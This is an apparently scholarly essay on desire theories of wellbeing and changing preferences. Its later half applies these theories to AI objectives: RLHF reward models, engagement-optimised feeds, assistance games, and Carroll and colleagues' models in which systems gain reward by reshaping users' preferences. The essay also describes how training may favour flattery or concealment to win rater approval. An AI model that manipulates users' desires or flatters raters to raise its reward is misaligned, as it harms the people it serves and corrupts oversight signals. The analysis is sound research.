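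On Lin's view, people don't benefit early, but the man does benefit at sixty from something he no longer cares about. Bradley illustrates this with someone who wants rhinos to exist until one of them scares away his dog. After that, he neither knows nor cares whether there are any rhinos, yet on Lin's view their existence keeps benefiting him until he dies. It would benefit him after his death too if Lin had not added that a person must exist to benefit. Bradley finds this addition arbitrary, because if people can benefit from things they have stopped wanting, it is hard to see why they must still be alive.

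Choo defends two principles that together imply that the man never benefits. A person cannot benefit from something at a time when she does not want it, and she cannot benefit before everything the benefit requires has happened. The man wants the landing at thirty, before it has happened, but no longer wants it at sixty, when it has.

### The coincidence rule and its difficulties

Heathwood's solution is the simplest that respects both principles. He counts a desire as satisfied only when a person wants something and gets it at the same time. This gives the right answer about the party, because the man wants easy listening while the music is playing. It also favours poetry over pushpin, since years of wanting poetry and getting it far outweigh one day without pushpin.

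He admits that the rule is not entirely clear, because it is hard to say whether a present desire about the future can ever coincide with its object. Suppose that at thirty a man wants to hear rock and roll at fifty, and that he will. If "he will hear rock and roll at fifty" is already true when he is thirty, his desire and its object coincide at thirty, and the rule no longer excludes anything. If the object exists only while the band is playing, a desire about the future benefits someone only if it lasts until the event. The rule deals with changing desires only on this stricter reading.

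On the strict reading, Helen gains nothing from having sung well, because she didn't care about it at the time. Choo thinks she does gain, and several other philosophers share his intuition. But he acknowledges that not everyone he has asked agrees with him about both Helen and people who lose a desire about the future. If the photographs make her wonder whether she sang well and she never finds out, it is not obvious that having sung well thirty years ago makes her life any better.

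Dorsey and Purves object that the rule treats distance in time differently from distance in space. Choo imagines that he is in Singapore while his wife, an astronaut, is on the moon. If she is unfaithful there, that is bad for him even though it happens far away, so it seems arbitrary to say that an event cannot affect him just because it happens at another time. Bradley answers that people ask how well off someone is now but never how well off someone is here. Choo thinks this confuses when a person benefits with whether she benefits at all.

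Bradley gives a more troubling case, in which you are stranded in Antarctica, have lost track of the date, and want the Yankees to win the World Series, which they do in October. On the coincidence rule, you benefit if it is now October but not if it is September or November. Bradley finds it hard to believe that the month could make this difference to someone in your position. He concludes that enjoyment matters rather than desire, so you are doing well if you are enjoying the thought of the Yankees winning. The awareness requirement that Forrester adds to the rule also gives the same answer for every month.

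Another explanation of the Mars case is that the man's desire was conditional. Perhaps he wanted people to colonise Mars only if he would still want it when they did. Many desires are like this. Someone who books a table for Saturday wants to eat then only if she is hungry. But Choo wants to look after his wife when they are old, whether or not he will want to by then. The man at thirty may have felt the same way about Mars, since people who care about humanity's future in space don't usually want that future to depend on whether they still care about it.

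David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* gives an example in which an abandoned desire does seem to matter. In one life, your first ten years of marriage are unhappy and end in divorce, but you soon remarry happily. In another, the same ten years lead to a happy relationship with your first partner. Velleman supposes that you are equally well off on each day of the two lives, but still thinks the second life may be better. The lost hope of saving your first marriage cannot make you worse off during your second marriage, when you no longer have that hope, and it cannot change how well off you were on earlier days.

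Velleman argues that the second life is better because of the story of your efforts, not because it satisfies an old desire as such. To test this, he supposes that throughout the bad years you also had an equally strong, idle wish to start afresh with someone else. Each life then satisfies one old desire and frustrates the other, but he still prefers the life in which your efforts paid off. If he is right, desire theorists can ignore the man's lost interest in Mars, since he never acted on it. They would have more trouble with an engineer who spent twenty years working on the rockets.

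### Desires that someone else has produced

Under the coincidence rule, desires that people have lost do not count, but desires they have just acquired count fully, whatever their source. Parfit's addict wants a dose each morning and gets it while he still wants it, so the rule does not explain why the addiction does not improve his life.

Philosophers have also imagined a counterpart to Nozick's experience machine that leaves the world as it is and changes a person's desires until she wants whatever happens. She is never frustrated again, but she also never has a reason to do anything. A theory that measures her good by how well the world matches her desires seems to imply that she could hardly be better off.

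Dorsey turned this into a question about prudence, which is concern for one's own good. His example is an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the remaining tests, or she can take a pill that will make her want to be an air force pilot, which she already is. If her good is the satisfaction of her desires, it is unclear why it would be more prudent to take the tests than the pill. The pill may even be the safer choice, since she might fail the tests.

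In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) calls this the problem of prudential neutrality and defends the desire theory against it. Yu argues that people have desires they are not attending to, which may include a desire not to have their other desires replaced in certain ways. If the pilot has this desire, the pill frustrates it. Most people plausibly do have it, since they would be alarmed to learn that somebody had changed their ambitions overnight. But this defence makes the wrongness of the pill depend on the pilot happening to have this further desire, and a strong enough pill could remove that desire too.

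Richard Arneson's version of the pill would change much more. He imagines being married to Sam and committed to his family and friends, to philosophy and to mountain biking. The pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, which he could easily have. Someone might refuse to compare the two lives because their desires have too little in common. Arneson points out that, on that view, if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake, yet most people would be very sad. John Rawls had made a related objection in 1982, calling people who would give up any attachment for greater overall satisfaction "bare persons".

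A desire theorist could deny that creating and satisfying a new desire benefits anyone. Some philosophers similarly hold that making people happy is good but that creating more happy people is not good in itself. Denying that new satisfied desires are a benefit would remove the case for Arneson's pill, because the satisfactions it offers all depend on desires it creates. But nearly everything adults value depends on desires that someone once encouraged in them, and a planner who designs schools partly decides what children will grow up to want. If created desires never counted, introducing children to music could do them no good. Counting them fully would mean that the planner should encourage whichever desires are easiest to satisfy.

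### Desires that shrink to fit

Desires can move towards what is available without anyone intervening to change them. Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which reviews earlier work on preference change, describes these "adaptive preferences" as changes that happen to a person without her intending them. Elster contrasted them with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and with learning from experience that one likes something. One sign of adaptation rather than learning is that the old preference returns as soon as the option does, for example if the fox wanted the grapes again once somebody lowered the branch.

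Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. Sen argued that people who live with hardship for long enough may stop wanting what they have no chance of getting, simply to make life bearable, so a measure based on satisfied desires will miss their deprivation. Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until they learned about it through a government programme.

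Suppose one of these women lacks clean water and wants it with a strength of 1. Her other desires are modest, and she satisfies them all, for a total strength of 10. A woman in a wealthy city also satisfies desires with a total strength of 10, but has an unmet desire of strength 6 for a bigger flat. The summative formula gives the villager 10 − 1 = 9 and the city dweller 10 − 6 = 4. Most people would find it very hard to accept that the villager is better off.

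Informed-desire theories handle this case fairly well, since the women came to want clean water when they learned more. They have more trouble with someone who knows exactly what she lacks and has truly stopped minding. But it isn't always a mistake to stop minding. A runner who loses a leg and gradually comes to care about chess instead of marathons has adapted to what is available to her, and few people would deny that her new interest is a guide to her good.

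Economists long avoided these questions by treating tastes as fixed. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker wrote that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes". Treating tastes as fixed may be reasonable for predicting how people respond to prices, but it leaves out the harm to the villager, which is partly a change in her tastes.

### The novel and the videos

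A numerical example helps to separate the possible standards. A woman's desire to finish a novel has a strength of 8, her desire to watch short videos has a strength of 2, and unmet desires count as zero. An adviser can help her with the novel, which gives her an even chance of finishing it and leaves no time for videos. Or he can change the strengths of her desires to 2 for the novel and 9 for the videos and then supply the videos for certain, in which case she will never finish the novel.

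*Scoring by desires held at the time* means judging each outcome by what the person wants when it happens. This is how the coincidence rule works. *Scoring by present desires* means judging every outcome, including later ones, by what the person wants now, before the adviser acts.

| | Help with the novel | Shift her wants and supply videos |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by desires held at the time | ½ × 8 = 4 | 9 |
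| Scoring by present desires | ½ × 8 = 4 | 2 |

If the adviser scores by the desires she holds at the time, he should shift her wants, because that scores 9 and even a guarantee of finishing the novel would score only 8. If he scores by her present desires, he should help her finish it as long as the chance of success is better than one in four.

The rankings stay the same if each unmet desire counts against her by its full strength instead of counting as zero. Helping is then worth (½ × 8) − (½ × 8) − 2 = −2 on both standards. Shifting her wants is worth 9 − 2 = 7 by the desires she will have and 2 − 8 = −6 by the desires she has now.

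Scoring by present desires seems right in this case, because the adviser would replace something she cares about with something easier to supply. The same concern applies to an AI system that can alter the preferences it is supposed to serve.

The same numbers can describe a case in which nobody tries to influence the woman. In this version, her lesser desire is to care for her father, not to watch videos. He falls ill, and over several months of visits she finds that looking after him matters to her more than anything else. That desire rises to a strength of 9, her desire to finish the novel falls to 2, and she puts the novel away to care for him. Caring for him is worth 9 by the desires she holds at the time but 2 by the desires she had at the start. Staying at her desk was worth 4 by either measure.

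Present desires now look like the wrong standard. They imply that it would have been better for her to go on writing, and that a friend concerned only for her good should have discouraged the visits before they could change her. Our approval of the change may come from moral admiration for her care of a sick parent rather than from a judgment about what is good for her. But the same problem arises if she takes up the cello after hearing one at a concert and gradually comes to love it more than writing. Nobody else gains much from that, and it would still be strange to call the years of playing a loss because she didn't care about the cello beforehand.

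A compromise between the standards does not help. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Richard Pettigrew's distinction between a person's values at a single time and the overall values she should use in making decisions, which give some weight to her values at other times. Suppose the woman's present desires get a weight of w and her later desires get the rest. The novel is worth 4 for any w, and the alternative is worth 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w. The alternative wins whenever w is below 5/7, so with equal weights it wins by 5.5 to 4. These values are the same whether the alternative is the videos, her father or the cello, so no choice of w can favour her father over the novel and the novel over the videos.

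Judging a course of events by the desires a person ends up with fails for the same reason. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for designing AI systems, evaluates events by whether the person would endorse them given her final preferences. The woman who cared for her father would probably endorse what happened. So would the woman with the videos, for whom the even chance of a novel is by then worth ½ × 2 = 1. The more thoroughly the adviser changes her desires, the more sincerely she will endorse the result.

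### Why the object and combo views do not settle this

Deciding what the basic good is does not settle whether the videos are worth 2 or 9 to the woman. On the object view, the desire that explains why the videos are good for her can be the one she has today, which makes them worth 2, or the one she will have while she watches them next year, which makes them worth 9. On the combo view, the valuable whole can combine next year's videos with either today's desire or next year's, so it too is worth 2 or 9.

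The object view doesn't have to be tied to present desires. Rabinowicz's version judges even imagined situations by what people actually want, but the version that van Roojen suggests goes by what people would want in the situation in question. A reviewer suggested to Van Weelden that the object and combo views might still disagree about prospects that never come about, such as the videos the woman never watches if the adviser helps with the novel. Van Weelden doubts that such cases could give anyone a reason to prefer the combo view.

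On the combo view, satisfied desires have intrinsic value in Korsgaard's sense, but this does not protect the woman from the adviser either. If he scores outcomes by the desires she will have at the time, a strong desire for videos combined with plenty of them is an intrinsic good of size 9, and he can produce it whenever he likes.

### Telling good changes from bad ones

The adviser's work and the father's illness have the same effect on the numbers, so the difference between them must lie in how her desires changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that serving people's informed preferences avoids the hardest question, because those preferences may change through drift, volition or transformation. The woman may have known all along exactly what caring for her father would be like. If so, the visits changed what she wanted rather than correcting a mistake about it.

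Whether a person makes a change herself doesn't settle whether it is legitimate. Nobody decides to fall in love with the cello, yet that change seems fine, while the fox made up his own mind about the grapes. Requiring consent in advance rules out the adviser if he works in secret, but it also rules out most of the ways a good education changes people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts satisfying an induced preference with the flourishing that comes from a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. Openness to revision counts against the adviser if the woman can no longer tire of her videos. But it also counts against some admirable commitments, such as a daughter's commitment to caring for her father, which reassures him partly because she couldn't easily talk herself out of it.

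A desire theorist who uses these tests also goes beyond her theory, on which people's good depends on what they want and whether they get it, not on how they came to want it. She can stay within the theory by using Yu's hidden desires. Suppose the woman wants, with a strength of 6, that nobody else should reshape her wants. If we score by the desires she holds at the time, helping with the novel is now worth 4 + 6 = 10, while shifting her wants is still worth 9, because it frustrates this new desire. Caring for her father is worth 9 + 6 = 15, because nobody else reshaped her wants when she changed. Both verdicts are right. Scoring by her present desires still gives the wrong verdict about her father, since the novel is worth 10 and caring for him is worth 2 + 6 = 8.

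This works only because 6 is enough. An adviser who could raise her desire for videos to 11 would again get the higher total. Some people do not have the further desire at all. A woman raised to believe that others should decide what she wants has no objection to being reshaped, so the calculation does not protect her, although Sen and Nussbaum were most worried about people like her.

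## How an AI system's objective is built from preferences

Developers who want an AI system to serve people's preferences have to turn those preferences into a number that training can maximise. Chatbot developers ask people to compare replies, which gives them stated preferences. Companies that run online feeds record what users click on and how long they stay, and treat this behaviour as revealing what users prefer. Some researchers study assistance games, in which a system starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns from what she does. These methods reward different things, and they differ in which of a person's desires count when her desires change.

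### Fitting a reward model to ratings

The usual method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, developers collect many prompts with two answers each and ask human raters which answer they prefer. They then train a *reward model* to predict the raters' choices. The reward model is usually a language model altered to produce a single number, or score, instead of text.

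According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard reward model comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. This gives each item a hidden strength p and assumes that people's choices are a noisy reflection of these strengths. The probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b is p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r turns this into the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

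P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, a gap of 2 about 88 per cent and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The gap reflects how consistently raters choose one reply over the other, but a simple comparison doesn't record how strongly they prefer it. If every rater slightly prefers a, the gap will be large. If 73 per cent slightly prefer a and the rest strongly prefer b, the gap will still be about 1 in favour of a.

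Comparisons also leave out how good either option is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with an engine that its owner can keep or replace. Keeping it is worth 1 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, while replacing it is worth −0.5 at either. The owner's preferences reveal the gaps between the two options, 1.5 and 0.7, but not how much either option is worth. One common training method recovers scores for keeping the engine of about 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, so the better situation gets the lower score. Similarly, comparing replies to a grieving man can establish which reply is better, but not how well off he is with either.

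Once they have a reward model, developers train the language model to produce replies that score highly. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the usual objective, which is to maximise the average value of

r(x, y) − α × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the reply, π is the model under training and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and α sets the size of the penalty for moving. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, explains that the penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation of the reward model.

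In the engine example, suppose a model starts out recommending that the owner of a low-mileage engine keep it 60 per cent of the time. Training on the original values raises this to 97 per cent with the penalty weight α at 0.5, but only to 76 per cent with α at 2. The penalty keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour, whether or not anyone preferred it.

### Satisfaction and reports of satisfaction

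Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which train will get her to her father's house by noon. She wants to arrive by noon, but a rater scores the reply after reading it, before anyone has caught the train. Unless the rater checks the timetable, they can score a confident wrong answer as highly as the right one.

RLHF therefore rewards a prediction of what a rater will report, not the desired thing or the satisfaction of the desire. The rater is often a hired annotator and not the woman who wants to catch the train, so the report isn't even about whether the rater's own desire was satisfied. The rating is useful only as a sign, like an X-ray that a patient hopes will show no broken bone.

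A hedonist should also distinguish the woman's rating from her pleasure. A reassuring reply may please her, and a hedonist counts that pleasure as good for her even if the reply is wrong. But she might also give a high rating without being pleased, out of politeness or because the reply sounds expert. Her satisfied desire, her pleasure and her report of satisfaction can each occur without the other two.

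Developers can misinterpret even sincere ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers several models of how raters compare stretches of behaviour. In one, raters prefer the stretch with the greater total reward. In another, they prefer the stretch with less regret, which means it comes closer to the best behaviour available. A chess program that defends a lost position perfectly gets a low total reward but has no regret. If raters judge by regret and developers assume they judge by total reward, the fitted scores may be wrong.

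After fitting, the reward model stays the same unless developers retrain it, so it scores new replies by raters' present desires, where "present" means the time when they made their comparisons. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that developers typically collect these preferences in single interactions. Such ratings don't show whether a person who talks to the chatbot for a year will be glad they did.

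### Clicks and watch time

A feed's operator does not need to ask users for ratings, because it can train a model to predict from a user's history how likely she is to click on each item or how long she will watch it. The feed shows her the items with the highest predictions, and the operator records what she does and uses the new data to improve the next round of predictions.

Users click on an item before they have seen it, so a click is better evidence that they want something than that they get it. A headline can attract many clicks and disappoint the people who read the article. Watch time covers the experience itself, but someone who would rather read in the evenings can still spend hours watching television. Sometimes the behaviour is what the user wants, as when someone wants to watch a particular concert and watches it. But an objective based on clicks or watch time counts the behaviour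 the same whether or not it is what the user wants.

These objectives score by the desires a user holds at the time, because each click depends on her state of mind when she makes it. If a feed has given her a taste for celebrity gossip over six months, her clicks on gossip count in full.

An objective's effects depend heavily on its time horizon. A feed that maximises only the next click is rewarded for showing clickbait, which gains a click now but loses the user's trust later. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also strengthens the incentive to change what users want, since the system has more time to collect the resulting clicks.

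A feed that appears to optimise only its next recommendation may in effect optimise a longer sequence. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how it would affect the user's total watch time for the session. That total depends on the recommendations that follow, so repeatedly retraining the predictor on the latest data gradually improves the whole sequence. Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that, with accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the sequence that maximises the long-term total. They add that real predictions are often poor, users change, and operators adjust their feeds for variety, and that nobody has yet studied how much these complications reduce a feed's influence.

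### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, proposes a less direct way to use behaviour. It describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on what happens in the world and on a parameter θ (theta) that represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Because they share a payoff, the person has a reason to teach and the robot gains by learning, without separate rewards for teaching or learning.

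Suppose the robot is helping a woman with her garden and initially considers it equally likely that she wants vegetables or flowers. She buys tomato seeds, which she would do with probability 0.9 if she wanted vegetables and 0.2 if she wanted flowers. The probability that she wants vegetables rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), about 82 per cent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that in the best pairs of strategies, the person also chooses actions partly for what they convey, and the robot interprets them with that in mind. For example, she might leave the seeds on the bench as a hint.

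Of the three methods, this one comes closest to a desire theory. The robot gets a reward for growing vegetables if she wants them, even if she never rates the result, and it gets none merely for persuading her to say she is delighted. One could say the reward is for the desired thing, as on the object view, or for the satisfaction of the desire, as on the combo view. The totals are the same if her preferences are fixed. The robot cannot observe the reward directly, so it has to infer her preferences from her behaviour. If it starts with the wrong assumptions about how people act on their preferences, it will work toward a garden she doesn't want.

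Assistance games are hard to solve. Early studies used at most about ten possible sets of preferences. *AssistanceZero* (2025) worked with about 10^400, closer to the variety of goals that real people have. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version with repeated interactions. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63 per cent of the best achievable result, in the sense the paper defines, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. The problem is worse with several people, because those with different preferences may have a reason to mislead the robot about what they want, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020).

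In the standard game θ never changes, so scoring by present desires gives the same result as scoring by desires held at the time. If the gardener loses interest in vegetables and buys tulip bulbs, a robot built on this assumption will treat the purchase as evidence that she wanted flowers all along.

### When the system can change the preferences

When a thing's value to someone depends on her desire for it, that value is extrinsic in Korsgaard's sense. An AI system can increase it by changing the world to suit her desires or by changing the desires themselves. Carroll and colleagues built a model in which both are possible.

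A Markov decision process is a standard model of a system acting over time. It consists of possible states of the world, actions the system can take, probabilities for what each action leads to, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process extends this model by giving the person a state θ, which the system's actions can also change. θ includes the person's preferences and anything else that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs and moods. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can receive different rewards under different values of θ.

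For an interaction of H steps, let θ₀ be the person's initial state, θₜ her state at step t, and θ_H her state at the end. If R(θ, t) is the score that θ gives to what happens at step t, the main candidates for the total are:

- Initial preferences: U = Σ R(θ₀, t)
- Concurrent preferences: U = Σ R(θₜ, t)
- Final preferences: U = Σ R(θ_H, t)

Each sum runs from step 0 to step H − 1. The initial objective scores each step by present desires, and the concurrent objective, which the paper calls "real-time reward", scores each step by the desires held at that step.

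The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. As he is now, Bob gives doing nothing a score of 10 and showing him conspiracy theories −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give doing nothing −100 and showing them 100. The totals over three steps are:

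| | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Concurrent preferences | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final preferences | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Bob's later desires make the change look worthwhile, as in the case of the woman whose adviser replaced her novel with videos. Under the concurrent objective, converting Bob scores higher than not converting him only from the third step, when the later gains have made up for his initial objection. Under the final objective, converting him scores higher even in a single step, because his objection never counts.

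Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about the concurrent objective. Suppose a person has only two possible reward functions, a particular action moves her permanently from one to the other, and nothing happens by chance. If a higher average score per step is possible after the change than before it, every optimal policy will change her, provided the horizon is long enough. This is because any loss from changing her occurs once, while the gain recurs at every step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because his conversion is reversible, but the same reasoning applies.

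Including θ in the state of the world and using a single reward function for everything does not avoid the problem, because that function must still score an event by some θ. If it uses the current θ, the result is the concurrent objective again. Once somebody has chosen an objective, an ordinary Markov decision process that keeps track of the whole history can represent it, so the difficulty is in choosing the objective.

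### Comparing Bob with his later self

The concurrent objective adds Bob's present scores to those of his converted self, so it requires a common scale, which preference comparisons do not provide. If we subtract 100 from both of the converted Bob's scores, he gives doing nothing −200 and conspiracy theories 0. The gap is still 200, so he would make the same choices. But converting him now totals −100 + 0 + 0 = −100, which is worse than leaving him alone. We can't determine from his comparisons which set of numbers is right. Clicks provide a common unit, but there is no reason to think that a click represents the same amount of wellbeing before and after a conversion.

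The objective can even go against what a person wants in every state of mind. In another of the paper's examples, a person has two possible states, and in both he prefers that the system do nothing. In the influenced state he scores doing nothing at 25 and influence at 20, but his scores are generally higher there than in his original state, and the system has to keep influencing him to hold him there. Continual influence until the last step therefore scores highest on the concurrent objective.

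A defender of the concurrent objective could argue that, if the numbers are correct, the converted Bob is better off. Or she could argue that Bob's initial score should be far lower than −100 if he objects to spending years as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that his later self could then raise his own scores to compensate, and neither self would have a reason to stop. That reply works if the scores are like votes, which people can exaggerate to get their way. It is weaker if the scores are meant to measure how good each year is for Bob, but then the defender needs some way to measure this other than asking him.

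If the system uses Bob's initial preferences, and he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns them, its best policy is to keep him one, and to make him one again if he recovers. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". Asking him again later may not help, since he will sincerely say that he wants to stay as he is. A therapy chatbot that used the initial preferences of a patient, Charlie, might likewise encourage the unhealthy ways of thinking he endorsed at the start.

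The initial objective also does not always preserve a person's initial preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write poetry, which changes his preferences, and he then scores his life −10 at every step.

### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight notions of what a system should optimise. The table gives each one's recommendation for Bob, who starts in his ordinary state, and for Derek.

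| Notion | How it scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | By the person's initial preferences | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
| Real-time reward | By his preferences at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | By his preferences at the end | Convert him | Encourage poetry until the last step |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences he would have had at that step without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
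| Constrained real-time reward | By his preferences at that step, allowing no influence on how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | By his current preferences, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences he could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

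ParetoUD is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then picks an allowed policy for which no other allowed policy is better by some of these sets and worse by none. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Bob's possible selves disagree, so the system does nothing for him.

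Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. In the table, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never lead the system to convert Bob or push Derek into poetry, and in both cases this is because the system does nothing. Doing nothing would be a poor rule for a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot, since people use these partly to change.

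The conclusion depends on judgements about which influence is undesirable, which the paper presents as its authors' own. In one example, Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but she would be glad of the nudges once she felt energetic. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so no single formula applied to these states and scores alone can imply both that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the system should leave Bob alone. The question can still have an answer, but that answer depends on facts about the two people that the model leaves out.

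### What the comparison assumes

The examples are deliberately simple. They show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. In them, the designer knows every set of preferences a person could reach and how actions bring each about. The paper argues that this strengthens its conclusion, since the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. That is a fair point about the choice of objective, but a designer who knew this much might also know enough about Bob and Diana to treat them differently.

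Some of the notions also require a clear idea of what it means for a system to do nothing. The paper says that a system influences someone if her preferences develop differently from how they would have if it had done nothing, and this includes accidental side effects. It is hard to say what doing nothing would be for a feed, because it has to show its posts in some order. Even showing the newest first could affect what people come to want.

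All eight notions assume that scores can be added up over time, which philosophers dispute. The model also cannot directly express preferences about how one's preferences change, so Yu's proposal that people may want others not to reshape their desires enters only through the scores for particular actions. The paper acknowledges that reward functions that scored changes from one θ to another would express this better.

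Matching training methods to the eight notions takes further assumptions. Feeds that plan over many steps come closest to real-time reward. For RLHF, the match depends on what counts as a step. If each step is a word or part of a word, RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater judges after reading the whole reply, which may already have affected her standards. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training may therefore favour flattery, an authoritative tone or concealment if these make a rater more likely to choose a reply. If each step is a complete reply in a conversation, ordinary RLHF resembles myopic reward. If developers learned a user's preferences once and then trained the system for long conversations, the objective would resemble initial reward.

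These matches are most exact when the system can tell what state of mind each person is in, people's preferences all change in the same ways, and the training data cover the whole range of people and situations. Otherwise, a reward model mixes judgements from different people in different moods, and the result may not be what any of them wants. Even for existing systems, it is therefore hard to say whose preferences the objective reflects, and when they held them.

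### Later models of changing preferences

Later papers have mostly extended this approach. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from a single user to a population. It points out that developers who personalise a system can still treat preferences as static, if they take the user's currently inferred preferences as the target. It then models how the strength of alignment interacts with environmental change, the connections between people and the differences among them.

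*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at people whose moral preferences shift while they are giving feedback, so even "initial preferences" can be ambiguous. Their later answers are the better guide if they are working out what they think as they go, but the earlier ones may be better if they have stopped considering all the information in front of them. Developers may not be able to tell which has happened from the ratings alone, so they need to know why the answers changed.

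Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran offer a more ambitious model in *Constructive Alignment*. They object that doing nothing always passes ParetoUD's test, so the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and want to govern it. Their model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences and divides the preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to general values. It also separates the actions a system learns to take from the design of the interface, which people are responsible for.

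The model distinguishes a person's true wellbeing over a whole course of events from the system's estimate of it, which comes from her behaviour, feedback and words. This marks the gap between satisfaction and reported satisfaction but does not close it, because the system can only maximise the estimate. Kanwal and Tran therefore add constraints on how it may do so. One of them, inner coherence, limits the conflict between a person's layers of preference:

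Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D measures how much the layers disagree at step t, given the person's situation sₜ. The factor γ can give less weight to later conflict, and ε is the limit on the total conflict the system may cause. For example, a feed that kept a man watching videos when he valued time with his children would build up a lot of conflict.

Somebody has to choose ε, and the constraint has a loophole. A system could also end the conflict by weakening the man's attachment to his children until he no longer minded watching videos. If it did this quickly, the total might be lower than if he had kept struggling for years. Kanwal and Tran would also restrict how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, which could prevent this. But a limit on the amount of change would equally restrict a therapy chatbot that helped Charlie give up the ways of thinking that were making him ill.

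## Whether choices and ratings show what is good for people

A feed that learns from clicks, or a chatbot that learns from ratings, can serve people's good only if the clicks and ratings reliably show what is good for them. A hedonist would call them reliable if they tracked what makes people happier, and a desire theorist would if they tracked what people want for its own sake. Researchers have found many cases where choices and ratings diverge from happiness or from what people say they want. A hedonist takes these gaps as evidence that getting what one wants often brings no benefit, but a desire theorist can reply that clicks and ratings measure desire badly.

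### Choosing against one's own happiness

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 a year and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other pays $140,000 but allows only 6. The 2,699 respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. Most answered both questions.

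On average, the two answers matched 83 per cent of the time. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, the mismatches more often favoured choosing money. Among the Denver patients who considered the two jobs, for example, 12 per cent expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while the reverse was true of only 1 per cent. When students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5 per cent gave mismatched answers, and these favoured neither fruit.

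Mismatches were most common for decisions that students had described as important in their own lives. In one scenario, the choice was between following a passion and pursuing a more practical career. Among students who expected a difference in happiness, 35 per cent thought they would be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career, while 3 per cent thought they would be happier in the practical career but would follow their passion.

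The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their choices, the other eleven aspects together accounted for 21 per cent, and all twelve accounted for 41 per cent. Happiness was by far the best single predictor. The next strongest were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status.

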